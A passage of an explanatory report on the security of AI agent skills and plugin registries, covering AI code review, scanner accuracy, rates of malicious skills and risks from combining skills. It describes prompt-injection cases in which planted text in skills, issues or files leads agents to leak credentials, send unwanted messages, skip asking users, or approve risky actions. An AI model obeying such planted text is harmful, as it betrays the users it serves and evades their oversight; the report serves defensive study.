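For *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026), Qodo ran the AI reviewer it sells on 90 well-known open-source projects in 11 programming languages. Qodo looked for pairs of merged pull requests in which one introduced a problem and a later one fixed it, and it reports 1,258 of them. The problems were probably real, since a developer wrote a fix each time, and they had all got past whatever review the projects did.

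The count doesn't show how good the AI reviewer is. Qodo chose the projects itself, and the number of defects that human reviewers missed means little without the number they caught. A maintainer would also want to know how often the tool flags harmless changes, since a person has to check each flag. A fairer test would give the tool a random sample of past pull requests without revealing which ones later needed a fix.

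Thompson offers some support for older automated services, which mainly ran fixed checks. Projects that adopted one had 80% fewer reported issues afterwards than comparable projects, but only eight projects did so, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 94%. Thompson found no effect on security issues. Current models can reason about code in ways those services couldn't, so this result is weak evidence of what an AI reviewer can find today.

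AI reviewers could change the "many eyes" argument considerably, because they don't get tired and every user could run one before installing a skill. But if most users run the same model, a thousand reviews may catch little more than one would, since they are likely to miss the same things. The text under review also becomes part of the AI reviewer's prompt, so a malicious SKILL.md can contain sentences meant for the reviewer, much as the attacker reached Cline's helper through its ordinary input. A project can limit the damage by not letting the AI reviewer merge or publish, and by treating its approval as advice to a person who makes the decision.

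### What review does besides catching defects

Defenders of open-source review often argue that counting missed vulnerabilities undervalues it, because review also deters attackers, teaches developers and speeds up repairs. Deterrence is the hardest of these benefits to measure, since an attacker who gives up leaves no trace. Review didn't deter the xz attacker, but the attacker had to spend more than two years doing useful work, which is more effort than most attackers would make. That protection is missing where strangers can publish skills without approval, as on skills.sh.

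The teaching benefits of review are better documented. Thompson cites earlier research finding that review spread knowledge through a team and made code easier to understand. Projects whose pull requests typically drew one more comment on specific lines also had about 9% fewer reported issues, though not fewer security bugs. *Increased security through open source* cites evidence, now nearly two decades old, that open-source projects released patches almost twice as fast as makers of closed software.

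To see whether adopting review makes a project more secure, Thompson searched GitHub histories for projects that had abruptly started reviewing at least half of their changes, and compared them with projects that hadn't. The effect depended on how many security issues a project had before. With *n* earlier issues, the fitted model gives

later security issues with review ÷ later security issues without it ≈ 1.93 × 0.978ⁿ.

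For a project with 50 earlier issues, the model predicts 21 later ones with review and 34 without. For a project with ten earlier issues, it predicts 13 with review and 9 without. It predicts fewer issues with review only when a project has had more than about 29. Thompson suspects that projects that adopt review also attract more users who report problems, which could hide a real benefit. Projects that moved to reviewing nearly everything showed no clear effect on security, perhaps because there were few of them. The finding supports review in projects with a history of security problems, but its value for a small project like `release-notes` remains uncertain.

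How people review seems to matter at least as much. In Chromium OS, Paul and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect if they had often reviewed the same file before and if the review took longer. They were less likely to catch one when the change touched more directories. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were also slightly less likely to catch one. These are associations from one large project, but they agree with the Chromium finding that relevant experience matters more than the number of reviewers.

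A maintainer can act on most of this with little effort. They can ask contributors to split a large change to `release-notes` into small ones and have the same person review the confirmation step each time. They can also ask that reviewer a specific security question, such as "Could the agent now publish in a situation where it used to wait?", instead of writing "Please review." Giving a specific security instruction is the only practice here that researchers have shown to help in a controlled experiment.

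## How common bad skills are, and what scanners detect

A reviewer can ask a specific security question about one change to `release-notes`, but nobody can do this for every skill in a registry of tens of thousands. So registries and users rely on scanners, programs that inspect a skill for signs of defects or malice. Researchers have also used scanners to estimate the share of skills that are bad, and their estimates range from 0.16% to 26%. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted.

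### Four kinds of finding

A skill can end up in such a count for any of these reasons:

- A risky capability is something the skill can do that would be dangerous if misused. `release-notes` has one, because it can publish software.
- An accidental vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker might exploit. `run_tests.sh` would have one if it inserted a branch's name into a command without checking it.
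- A reachable vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker's text can get to when an agent uses the skill. If the agent only ever tests the main branch, a stranger's branch name never gets to the script.
- Confirmed malice means there is evidence that the author built the skill to do harm, for example because it sent planted passwords to an outside server during a test.

A single audit can produce very different rates depending on what it counts as a bad skill. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh by the security firm Snyk, which found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills (37%), at least one critical issue in 534 (13%) and a confirmed malicious payload in 76 (1.9%).

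### Skills with risky patterns

The 26% figure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates and unsuitable files. They then searched for 14 patterns, from hidden instructions to software dependencies without a fixed version, and had a language model check the matches. After that check, 8,126 skills (26.1%) still had at least one match.

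The study uses "vulnerability" for malicious, careless and merely dangerous code, because its method can't reliably distinguish them. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the most common pattern was a dependency without a fixed version. If `run_tests.sh` installed the latest version of a testing tool instead of a fixed one, `release-notes` could be counted in the 26.1%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This figure is a poor estimate of how many skills are malicious, because they assigned severity to patterns rather than to skills. One high-severity pattern is collecting access keys from environment variables, and many legitimate programs read their keys from there to log in to a service.

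The 26.1% figure is more credible as the share of skills that deserve a closer look. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand to check the method. In that sample, 86.7% of the skills it flagged had a real finding (precision), and it flagged 82.5% of all the skills that had one (recall). Four of the eight false alarms were security tools that need access to sensitive files or systems.

### Flaws left by mistake

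Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only for exposed passwords, access keys and similar secrets in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on SkillsMP. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates, and tests in a sandbox with fake credentials reduced these to 1,427. Three reviewers then confirmed 520 affected skills (3.1%), of which 437 had careless authors and 83 were malicious.

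In 73.5% of the accidental issues, a program printed a credential, as programmers often do when debugging. This would matter less in ordinary software, but in an agent, a script's output goes into the model's prompt, so an attacker's instructions later in the session could get the agent to reveal the credential.

A census of all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 found fewer leaks of this kind. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, confirmed 22 by reading code and estimated about 125 more, for a total of about 0.3% of skills. Chen and colleagues reported confirmed leaks in 352 skills, about 2% of their sample. Different methods probably explain some of the gap, since running a skill can expose secrets that don't appear in its files.

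The census mainly shows why it matters whether an agent's input can reach a flaw. Li and colleagues found 1,555 skills that depended on a package version with a publicly known vulnerability, half of all skills whose dependencies they could identify. An agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of them (3.0%). Often the skill listed a package without ever loading it, or never called the vulnerable function.

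Flaws in the skill authors' own scripts were exploitable much more often than flaws in dependencies. An automated screen flagged 848 skills for flaws in their own scripts, and manual review confirmed 315. Li and colleagues reproduced 22 flagged cases in a sandbox and got a harmless test payload to run in 21. They also tried to exploit 14 dependency flaws, and none worked. They chose some cases to cover different kinds of flaw, so 21 in 22 is not an estimate for all 315. Still, a registry that has to choose should investigate flaws in authors' own code before dependency alerts.

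Reachability also depends on the harness. Li and colleagues gave 200 flagged skills to an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and planted commands in the material it read. The agent ran the planted command with 97 of the skills, but only 10 of those commands ran through a flaw in the skill itself. In most of the other cases, the agent's own command shell ran the command before the skill started. When the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks, 92 worked again with the shell, but only 10 worked when they replaced the shell with a tool that starts programs directly and left the skills unchanged.

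Altogether, 381 skills (0.8%) had a confirmed code flaw, a reachable dependency flaw or a confirmed leak. These skills had slightly more downloads than the typical skill on ClawHub, and 83% of them were still listed six months later.

### Skills built to do harm

The highest published rates of malicious skills come from ClawHub's first months. In an audit published as ClawHavoc, the security firm Koi found that 341 of 2,857 skills (11.9%) were malicious. By 16 February 2026, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, or just under 8%. Some of the newly counted malicious skills posed as security scanners. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, notes that over 300 of the original malicious skills falsely claimed that the agent had to install something else first.

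In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a far lower rate. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public GitHub projects. They used pattern searches and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran those in a sandbox with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious when run, and two reviewers confirmed that 157 (0.16% of all the skills collected) were malicious.

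The researchers describe their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound. The sandbox stopped each skill after 60 seconds, and they never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also examined a tenth of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious. In this sample, 1.9% were attacks the sandbox had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the unconfirmed suspicious skills. Another 93.2% contained code that would run only under conditions the test hadn't produced. The researchers don't report how much of this dormant code was harmful, so the true rate of malicious skills could be well above 0.16%.

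In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported finding 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub by combining their own scanner with sandbox tests and manual checks.

| Study | What it counted | Skills examined | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Dangerous, careless or malicious patterns | 31,132 | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Koi, first report | Malicious skills | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
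| Chen and colleagues | Exposed credentials, accidental or deliberate | 17,022 | 520 | 3.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious skills | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Accidental flaws confirmed by hand | 48,682 | 381 | 0.8% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Malicious skills confirmed by their behavior | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Koi's rate of malicious skills is about 75 times the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues found, and definitions can't explain the gap. The type of registry probably explains part of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues studied two registries that index skills from all over GitHub, including many that their authors never submitted anywhere. Koi studied ClawHub, which takes uploads and, according to Snyk, required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account to publish. ClawHub was also small and under a large attack when Koi did its count. The standard of proof differed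 too, since Liu, Chen and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it behaved suspiciously in a sandbox and two reviewers agreed.

A few attackers can also change these rates quickly. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, so the rate would have fallen by about half if a registry had deleted that attacker's skills just before the count. These rates don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people choose.

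### Rules, models and sandboxes

A rule-based scanner searches files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it, or compares their hashes with those of known malware. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can flag a warning against a command as if it were an instruction to run it. Li and colleagues' rules for risky installation commands matched 3,440 SKILL.md files, but the researchers estimate that only 910 of these contained a genuine instruction. One rule produced 2,232 of the matches, mostly from security warnings and placeholder text.

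A model-based scanner uses a language model to assess the skill. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, uses Gemini 3 Flash to read a skill's instructions and scripts and summarise what the skill actually does, even if that differs from its description. This can reveal a connection between two files that each look harmless. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions required the agent to run a backup script on the finished file. Backup steps and scripts that upload files are both ordinary, but this script sent the user's file to a stranger's server.

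Models are less consistent than rules. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran their model-based check three times on the same skills, 94.5% of the verdicts were identical. Zhao and colleagues try to reduce this inconsistency by using a model only to translate a skill's instructions into simple program steps. Their scanner then links these steps to the skill's scripts and applies fixed rules to how data flows through both.

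A sandbox scanner runs the skill on an isolated machine, often with fake credentials, and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. This can provide the strongest evidence of malice, because the scanner records the harmful act itself. However, it covers only what happens during the run, so code that stays dormant can pass. A sandbox that runs the whole agent could also detect an unapproved release by `release-notes`, if someone set it up to check for one.

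### How scanners perform on a benchmark

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that it treated as harmless. The researchers recovered 703 of the malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and took 27 from scanners' own test files. A language model wrote the other 3,214, which the researchers kept only after they passed a check in a sandbox. The table gives six of the results.

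| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many malware engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The three configurations that use a model detected far more malicious skills than the others but also raised many more false alarms. Many legitimate skills install programs, run commands and request access keys, so a scanner has to determine whether the skill's stated task justifies these actions. The two columns need to be read together because a scanner can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging everything. Guo and colleagues also tried a tool for detecting manipulative prompts that did this, flagging all 7,944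 skills, so its results were useless for telling malicious skills from legitimate ones.

Harmful instructions were harder to detect than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 99.2% of the skills that attacked through code but 74.8% of those that attacked through instructions alone. It flagged 35.8% of the skills that made the agent put biased or false content into its answers.

The choice of test skills can reverse the scanners' ranking. On the 703 real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Most of the real skills delivered known kinds of malware in much the same way, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal flagged nearly all skills of this type but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an 88% detection rate for a scanner that misses most other attacks.

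The false-alarm figures also need caution, because Guo and colleagues chose harmless skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, so the selection partly explains VirusTotal's near-perfect result. The detection rates may not hold for attacks that people devise in future, because one model wrote most of the malicious skills.

### What remained after ClawHub added screening

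ClawHub began using VirusTotal in February 2026, after the first reports of malicious skills. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the registry checks each skill's hash against VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, VirusTotal analyses the files. ClawHub also added ClawScan, its own system for assessing each skill.

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that this screening had not blocked. Two of them used the same false installation requirement as ClawHavoc to install programs that steal data from Macs. In mid-May, one of these two still had a "Pass" from the automated audit and the other had no verdict. Another skill delivered similar malware in a form that many scanners don't fully process. It was still available in mid-May, although the security firm JFrog had exposed it in March.

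The remaining two contained little that a malware scanner would detect. Both did harm by making the agent serve someone else's interests over its user's. One gave financial advice and steered users to products that earned its publisher a commission, from a list the publisher could change at any time. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before the agents did.

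Unit 42 found five skills that the screening missed, but it doesn't say how many skills it checked, so the screening's failure rate is unknown. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

On 1 June, ClawHub announced that it would also use SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and similar risks. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an OpenAI Codex agent receives the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own rules, and ClawScan then rates each new version as clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings can't block a skill by themselves.

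The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc et al., 2026) compared their results for 67,453 skill versions and found that the overlap between any two was at most 10.4% of the skills flagged. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan rated 206 versions as malicious and 25,504, more than a third of the dataset, as suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the malicious versions. SkillSpector had flagged 6.8% of the malicious versions but 75.3% of the suspicious ones.

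These figures suggest that VirusTotal mainly detects malware and SkillSpector mainly detects risky capabilities, so they can disagree without either being wrong. The figures don't show how accurate either scanner is, because ClawScan's verdicts rely partly on the scanners' own results. Koc and colleagues therefore treat each scanner's accuracy as unknown.

### Why most alarms are false

When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags. Then

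share of flagged skills that are malicious = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a scanner flags 90% of malicious skills and 5% of harmless ones, which no configuration in MalSkillBench achieved. Among the 98,380 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues collected, 157 of them malicious, it would give these results:

- 157 × 0.90 ≈ 141 malicious skills flagged
- 98,223 × 0.05 ≈ 4,911 harmless skills flagged
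- 141 / (141 + 4,911) ≈ 2.8% of flagged skills malicious

The scanner would flag about 5,050 skills, and roughly 35 of every 36 would be false alarms. Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill, so one person would need at least 1,250 hours to check every alarm.

On ClawHub at the time of Koi's first audit, the same scanner would have flagged about 307 of the 341 malicious skills, along with 126 harmless ones, so 71% of its alarms would have been correct. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence that a skill is malicious on a registry under heavy attack than on one where malicious skills are rare.

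The same arithmetic applies to developers' published accuracy figures. Zhao and colleagues' scanner had an average precision of 80.2% and a recall of 95.2% on a benchmark of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, which implies it flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If 0.95% of skills are malicious, as in their ClawHub study, the same false-alarm rate would reduce precision to about 4%. This is why they needed further tests and manual checks before calling a skill malicious.

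Checking skills in stages makes human review manageable. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, only 3.7% of the 4,287 skills that failed the first check were confirmed as malicious, compared with 21% of the 762 that also behaved suspiciously in the sandbox. The sandbox stage left people with hundreds of skills to examine instead of thousands. A registry can use the same approach, and might hold flagged skills for human review, since deleting them all automatically would mostly remove legitimate skills.

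### What a clean scan supports

A clean scan lowers the probability that a skill is malicious, but the remaining risk depends on where the skill came from. With the scanner in the example, the share of malicious skills on the large registries would fall from about 1 in 627 before the scan to about 1 in 5,900 among those that passed. On ClawHub at the time of Koi's audit, it would have fallen from 1 in 8 to 1 in 71.

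These figures hold only if attackers don't adapt. An attacker can run a publicly available scanner before publishing and revise the skill until it passes, and then the scanner's 90% detection rate no longer applies. A clean result is most reliable for ruling out known malware reused with little change, which accounts for most real attacks so far.

A clean result is useful as evidence only if it comes with the scanner's name and version, the scan date, the hash of the files, and a measured detection rate for the kind of attack in question. VirusTotal's results for malware delivery, for example, are little help to someone worried about stolen credentials. A clean result also covers only the files scanned, so it can't rule out harm from content that changed after the scan or from flaws that appear only when several plugins work together.

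A scan for malice also can't support the maintainer's claim that the agent running `release-notes` publishes without approval in fewer than one run in a thousand. Some malicious skills interfere with approval, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found one that forbids the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. A scanner might detect that ban, but a developer who deletes the question in step 3 leaves no text for it to detect.

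## Combining plugins, and limiting what they can do

Suppose the maintainer installs two more skills alongside `release-notes`, both of which have passed a careful review. `support-digest` reads customers' private emails and lists the bugs they mention most. `site-news` posts text to the project's public website. The maintainer then asks the agent to post news about the bugs fixed in the latest release, and the agent publishes a paragraph that names a customer and describes a weakness in that customer's systems.

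A set of plugins can be unsafe even if each one passed its review. The leak requires two abilities, reading private text and publishing text, and each reviewer saw a skill with only one of them. Neither skill malfunctioned. `support-digest` put the emails into the model's prompt, and the model could then use them in anything it wrote for `site-news`.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this point. In Spera's model, a rule says that anyone who has all the abilities in one list also gains those in another. Let cl(A) be everything that follows from a starting set of abilities A. If the only rule is that reading and posting together allow a leak, then

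- cl({read}) = {read}
- cl({post}) = {post}
- cl({read, post}) = {read, post, leak}

Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and notes that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The counterexample implies that reviewing each part more carefully can't remove the problem. In this model, parts can only add abilities, so removing a part from a safe set always leaves a safe set. Real plugins can break this rule, because a plugin's hooks may block dangerous commands, and uninstalling the plugin removes that protection.

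### Counting the combinations

A set of *n* skills contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 30 skills make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer would need about 109 hours for the pairs and more than 1,000 for the triples. Updating one of the 30 skills means reviewing the 29 pairs and 406 triples that include it again. Adding a thirty-first skill creates 30 more pairs and 435 more triples.

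Small risks also add up across this many combinations. If each of the 435 pairs had an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999⁴³⁵, or about 35%. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula but describes it as a rough way of accounting for risk, since real failures aren't independent.

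Most pairs of skills are unrelated, and a reviewer can skip them by listing what each skill can do and examining only the sets that combine dangerous abilities. This works only if the reviewer knows which skills are in use together.

### Skills that bring in other skills

Installing one skill can add many other parts. *Skills Are Not Islands* found that 36.6% of 1.43 million skills rely directly on another skill, a software package or an outside service. Only 1.4% have a metadata field that could declare such dependencies, so the researchers built a tool to recover them from the skills' instructions and scripts. On 500 hand-labelled skills, 92% of the dependencies the tool reported were real, and it found 98% of those that existed.

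In one extreme case, the skill `windows-95-web-designer` lists no packages itself but brings in 1,754 through the three other skills it names. Among skills with dependencies, 22.4% get packages only through the skills they reuse, so a reviewer who reads just the installed skill won't see those packages. A reviewer can also mistake one skill for another, because 58.7% of skills share a name with at least one other.

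Warning signs also appear in skills' dependencies. The study found 6,097 skills that either contained text patterns associated with downloading and running a program or depended on something that did. For 63.8% of these skills, the pattern was only in a dependency.

### Running harmless skills together

Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench, a set of tests of how agents behave when skills interact. One test has 150 cases, each pairing a read-only skill that finds a target, such as a file or a device, with a skill that can act on a target. The researchers ran nine models with neither skill, with each skill alone and with both, and counted harm only if the agent acted on the same target it had just found.

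The other two tests check whether one skill's output makes an agent too trusting. In one, the agent receives a request to install something harmful, with or without an earlier endorsement from a review skill. In the other, it decides whether to approve a risky request after reading either unrelated text or advice from a skill that favors the request but does not authorise it.

| Test | Harm rate in the comparison condition | Harm rate with the combination | Range across models with the combination |
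|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target, then act on it | 1.4% | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| Endorse, then install | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% to 100% |
| Advise, then approve | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% to 88.4% |

The low comparison rate in the target test is less informative than it looks, because the scoring rule requires the agent both to find the target and to act on it, and an agent with only one of the skills could hardly fail. The 33.6% rate, which the researchers obtained with ordinary task wording, is the useful figure. Telling the agent to use both skills raised it only to 35.9%. The choice of model mattered far more, with rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

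The installation test is weaker evidence that skills with no faults of their own can cause harm in combination, because a review skill that endorses something harmful is itself faulty. The test does show how much damage a faulty review skill can do. Some of the malicious skills on ClawHub posed as security scanners, and an agent that trusted one might have installed other malicious skills on its recommendation.

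All the side effects took place in a mock environment without the permission rules of a real harness, so the rates reflect what agents attempt when no such rules restrict them.

### How many pairs are dangerous

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often skills, alone or in pairs, have dangerous combinations of abilities. Its tool, SkillReact, used text patterns to label which of eight abilities each of 1,520 ClawHub skills had. It then checked for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. More than half of the skills (57%) contained a forbidden combination alone. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of the remaining 651 skills, 22.25% contained one.

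Most of these alarms were false. Two language models assessed 200 flagged combinations, and a person then checked every one. After weighting for how common each combination was, an estimated 18.2% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Many of the false alarms came from a skill that only mentioned an ability in its documentation. Only 2 of the 20 file-and-network combinations checked were real risks. The estimate relies on a single auditor, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding.

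Wang and colleagues project from this that about 4% of the pairs are risky. If someone installed 30 skills at random from the 651 that passed, SkillReact would flag about 97 of the 435 pairs on average, and about 18 of them would be real risks.

A real risk here means only that the ingredients for harm are present. To test whether the pair itself causes harm, Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, changing only the skills in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the supposedly dangerous pair. In this test, the explicit request mattered more than the skills. A coding agent can usually read files, run commands and reach the network before anyone installs a skill, so a skill often just gives it an occasion to use these abilities.

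*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard of proof. It analysed 1,587 skills, which form about 1.26 million pairs, from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. Its scanner traces how one skill's output could reach another skill's action. Three outside analysts reviewed the results and confirmed two dangerous pairs.

One pair combines a skill that searches the user's past Claude Code sessions with another developer's skill that sends Slack messages. If a past session contains an instruction that a stranger planted in a GitHub issue, the agent may read it and send a message the user didn't want. With shell commands approved in advance, this happened in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 of 12 with GLM-5. The other pair sent a login token to an attacker's server in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

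The two studies' counts differ because Wang and colleagues counted plausible combinations of abilities, while Gandhi and colleagues counted complete attack paths. The count of two attack paths is also probably too low, since nobody knows how many the scanner missed. The larger estimate helps a reviewer decide which pairs to examine, and the two confirmed cases show that popular, well-meant skills can combine to do harm.

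### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers have long had a way to reason about parts that depend on one another. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the author of each part states what it guarantees, provided that certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. A checker then confirms that the guarantees of the other parts satisfy those assumptions. For the two skills, the statements might be:

| Skill | Guarantee | Assumption |
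|---|---|---|
| `support-digest` | It puts email text only into the agent's session | Nothing sends text from the session out of the computer |
| `site-news` | It posts exactly the text it receives, and only to the project's website | The text contains nothing private |

The check fails in both directions before anyone runs the agent. `site-news` sends out text from the session, and `support-digest` doesn't guarantee that the text is free of private details. A script in `support-digest` could solve this by sorting the emails into fixed categories and passing on only the totals. The model would then never see the emails, and `site-news` would receive nothing private from this skill.

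In general, let part *i* guarantee Gᵢ whenever its assumption Aᵢ holds, and let E stand for the known facts about the computer. The set keeps all its guarantees if, for every part,

E and the guarantees of all the other parts ⇒ Aᵢ.

The reasoning can become circular, because two parts might each rely on the other's guarantee and fail together. The usual remedy is to prove that each part keeps its guarantee at every step if the others kept theirs at all earlier steps.

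With this method, 30 skills need 30 statements instead of thousands of separate reviews. But authors have to think of the right assumptions, and the author of `support-digest` may never have imagined a skill like `site-news`. Spera adds that assume-guarantee methods check a fixed set of parts against a property chosen in advance, whereas agents keep gaining abilities. Neither author can guarantee what the model will copy from one skill to the other, either. An assumption is most dependable when the harness or operating system enforces it, for example by cutting off the session's network access.

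### What SkillFortify proves

Proving which resources a skill can use is easier than proving what it will do with private text. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that attempts the first kind of proof. The tool assigns a skill one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) for each of eight resources, including files, the network and the command shell. It infers these levels from the skill's contents and compares them with those the skill's author declared.

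Let I(r) be the inferred level for resource *r* and D(r) the declared one. The main theorem states that if I(r) ≤ D(r) for every resource, then any access the skill makes, at level ℓ, satisfies

ℓ ≤ I(r) ≤ D(r).

The first inequality holds only for operations that SkillFortify extracts from the files. The theorem does not cover commands that a script assembles while running, or the model's behavior, including how it interprets a skill's instructions. Bhardwaj's attacker model also assumes a sandbox that nobody can break out of. Another theorem describes what a correct sandbox would guarantee while a skill runs, but Bhardwaj leaves building one to future work.

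For `release-notes`, the theorem could limit what the commands in `run_tests.sh` access. It doesn't cover step 3, because deleting the question changes no access level. `support-digest` and `site-news` would also both pass. Bhardwaj argues that two confined skills remain confined when combined, and the pair does stay within its combined access levels. But those levels include reading files and writing to the network, which is enough for the leak. Bhardwaj lists the security of combinations as future work.

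SkillFortify can still help with combinations if the user sets a strict enough policy. Its installer rejects any skill that needs an ability outside an allowed list. If the list excludes the network, no set of accepted skills, however large, has declared network access, so nobody has to count pairs. However, the user then can't install `site-news`.

In a test on generated skills, SkillFortify detected 250 of 270 malicious ones and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj separates this result from the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the tool will detect all malice or avoid false alarms. Matching known patterns accounted for every detection, and information-flow analysis added none.

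### Requested limits and enforced limits

A requested limit works only if the model follows it. Step 3 of `release-notes` is one example, and a sentence in SKILL.md such as "do not read files outside this project" is another. An enforced limit works whatever the model produces, because the harness or the operating system blocks the action. You can tell them apart by asking whether the action would still be blocked if the agent tried it.

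A permission manifest lists the abilities that a plugin needs. The manifest for `release-notes` might list reading the project's files, running its tests and publishing a release. A reviewer can check the manifest for what Badhe and colleagues call permission inflation, a request for privileges that the advertised job doesn't require. But a manifest is only a request until a program enforces it, and Gandhi and colleagues assume that only the running agent's settings decide what a skill may do.

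Those settings are often broader than any one skill needs. If the user allows shell commands so that `release-notes` can run its tests, every other skill in the session can use the same permission. Some plugins need several powerful abilities, so a long manifest alone doesn't show that the author asked for too much.

A sandbox limits what a running program can do. The operating system can hide some folders, block all but a few network addresses and withhold the keys to online services. However, a sandbox that lets `support-digest` read the emails and lets `site-news` reach the website also permits the leak, because each action is legitimate on its own. Restricting network access to the project's website doesn't control what text is sent there.

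Separating the two jobs works better. The user can run `support-digest` in a sandbox without network access, check the list it produces, and pass that list to a second session that can't read the emails. Separation also reduces the number of skill combinations. Two separate groups of 15 skills have 210 pairs and 910 triples in total, while one group of 30 has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. This reduction holds only if the groups share no files, since a shared folder would let skills in one group affect skills in the other.

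### Confirmation steps and approval fatigue

Some actions are harmful only in certain circumstances, which a fixed rule can't detect. A confirmation step leaves the decision to a person. For `site-news`, the harness could show the user the exact text and destination, and post only if they agree. Gandhi and colleagues consider it only partial protection to instruct the agent to ask, because malicious text in the agent's input may lead it to ignore the instruction.

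An enforced confirmation step still depends on the user's attention. People who receive many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day for 20 working days, and one of those 1,200 requests is harmful. If the user reads one request in ten, chosen at random, the harmful one has a 90% chance of being approved unread. An "always allow" rule saves effort but removes the check for every later command it covers.

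Tests of confirmation steps can miss this problem. Gandhi and colleagues tested repairs for 55 weaknesses, and 47 of them blocked the attack in all three trials. The researchers played the user, refusing harmful actions and approving legitimate ones. For the 21 repairs that changed permission or approval settings, the results therefore show what can happen when the user makes no mistakes.

One remedy is to ask the user to approve only the actions that matter. To fix the Slack pair, the researchers compared eight other skills for sending Slack messages. Only one both worked with the user's agent and had an approval setting that the harness enforced separately from the shell. With that skill, the user can let ordinary commands run without approval and still approve each message.

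Another remedy is to let a model make the decision, as Claude Code's auto mode does, but the model may be swayed by the text it reads. In the approval test by Xie and colleagues, related background text alone raised the average rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, and favorable advice from another skill raised it to 34.0%. GPT-5.4 became slightly stricter, while Kimi-K2's rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%. The test didn't include Claude Code's classifier, so these rates don't apply to it, but anyone who relies on such a classifier should check whether a reassuring remark in a file can change its decision.

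### When someone edits the harness

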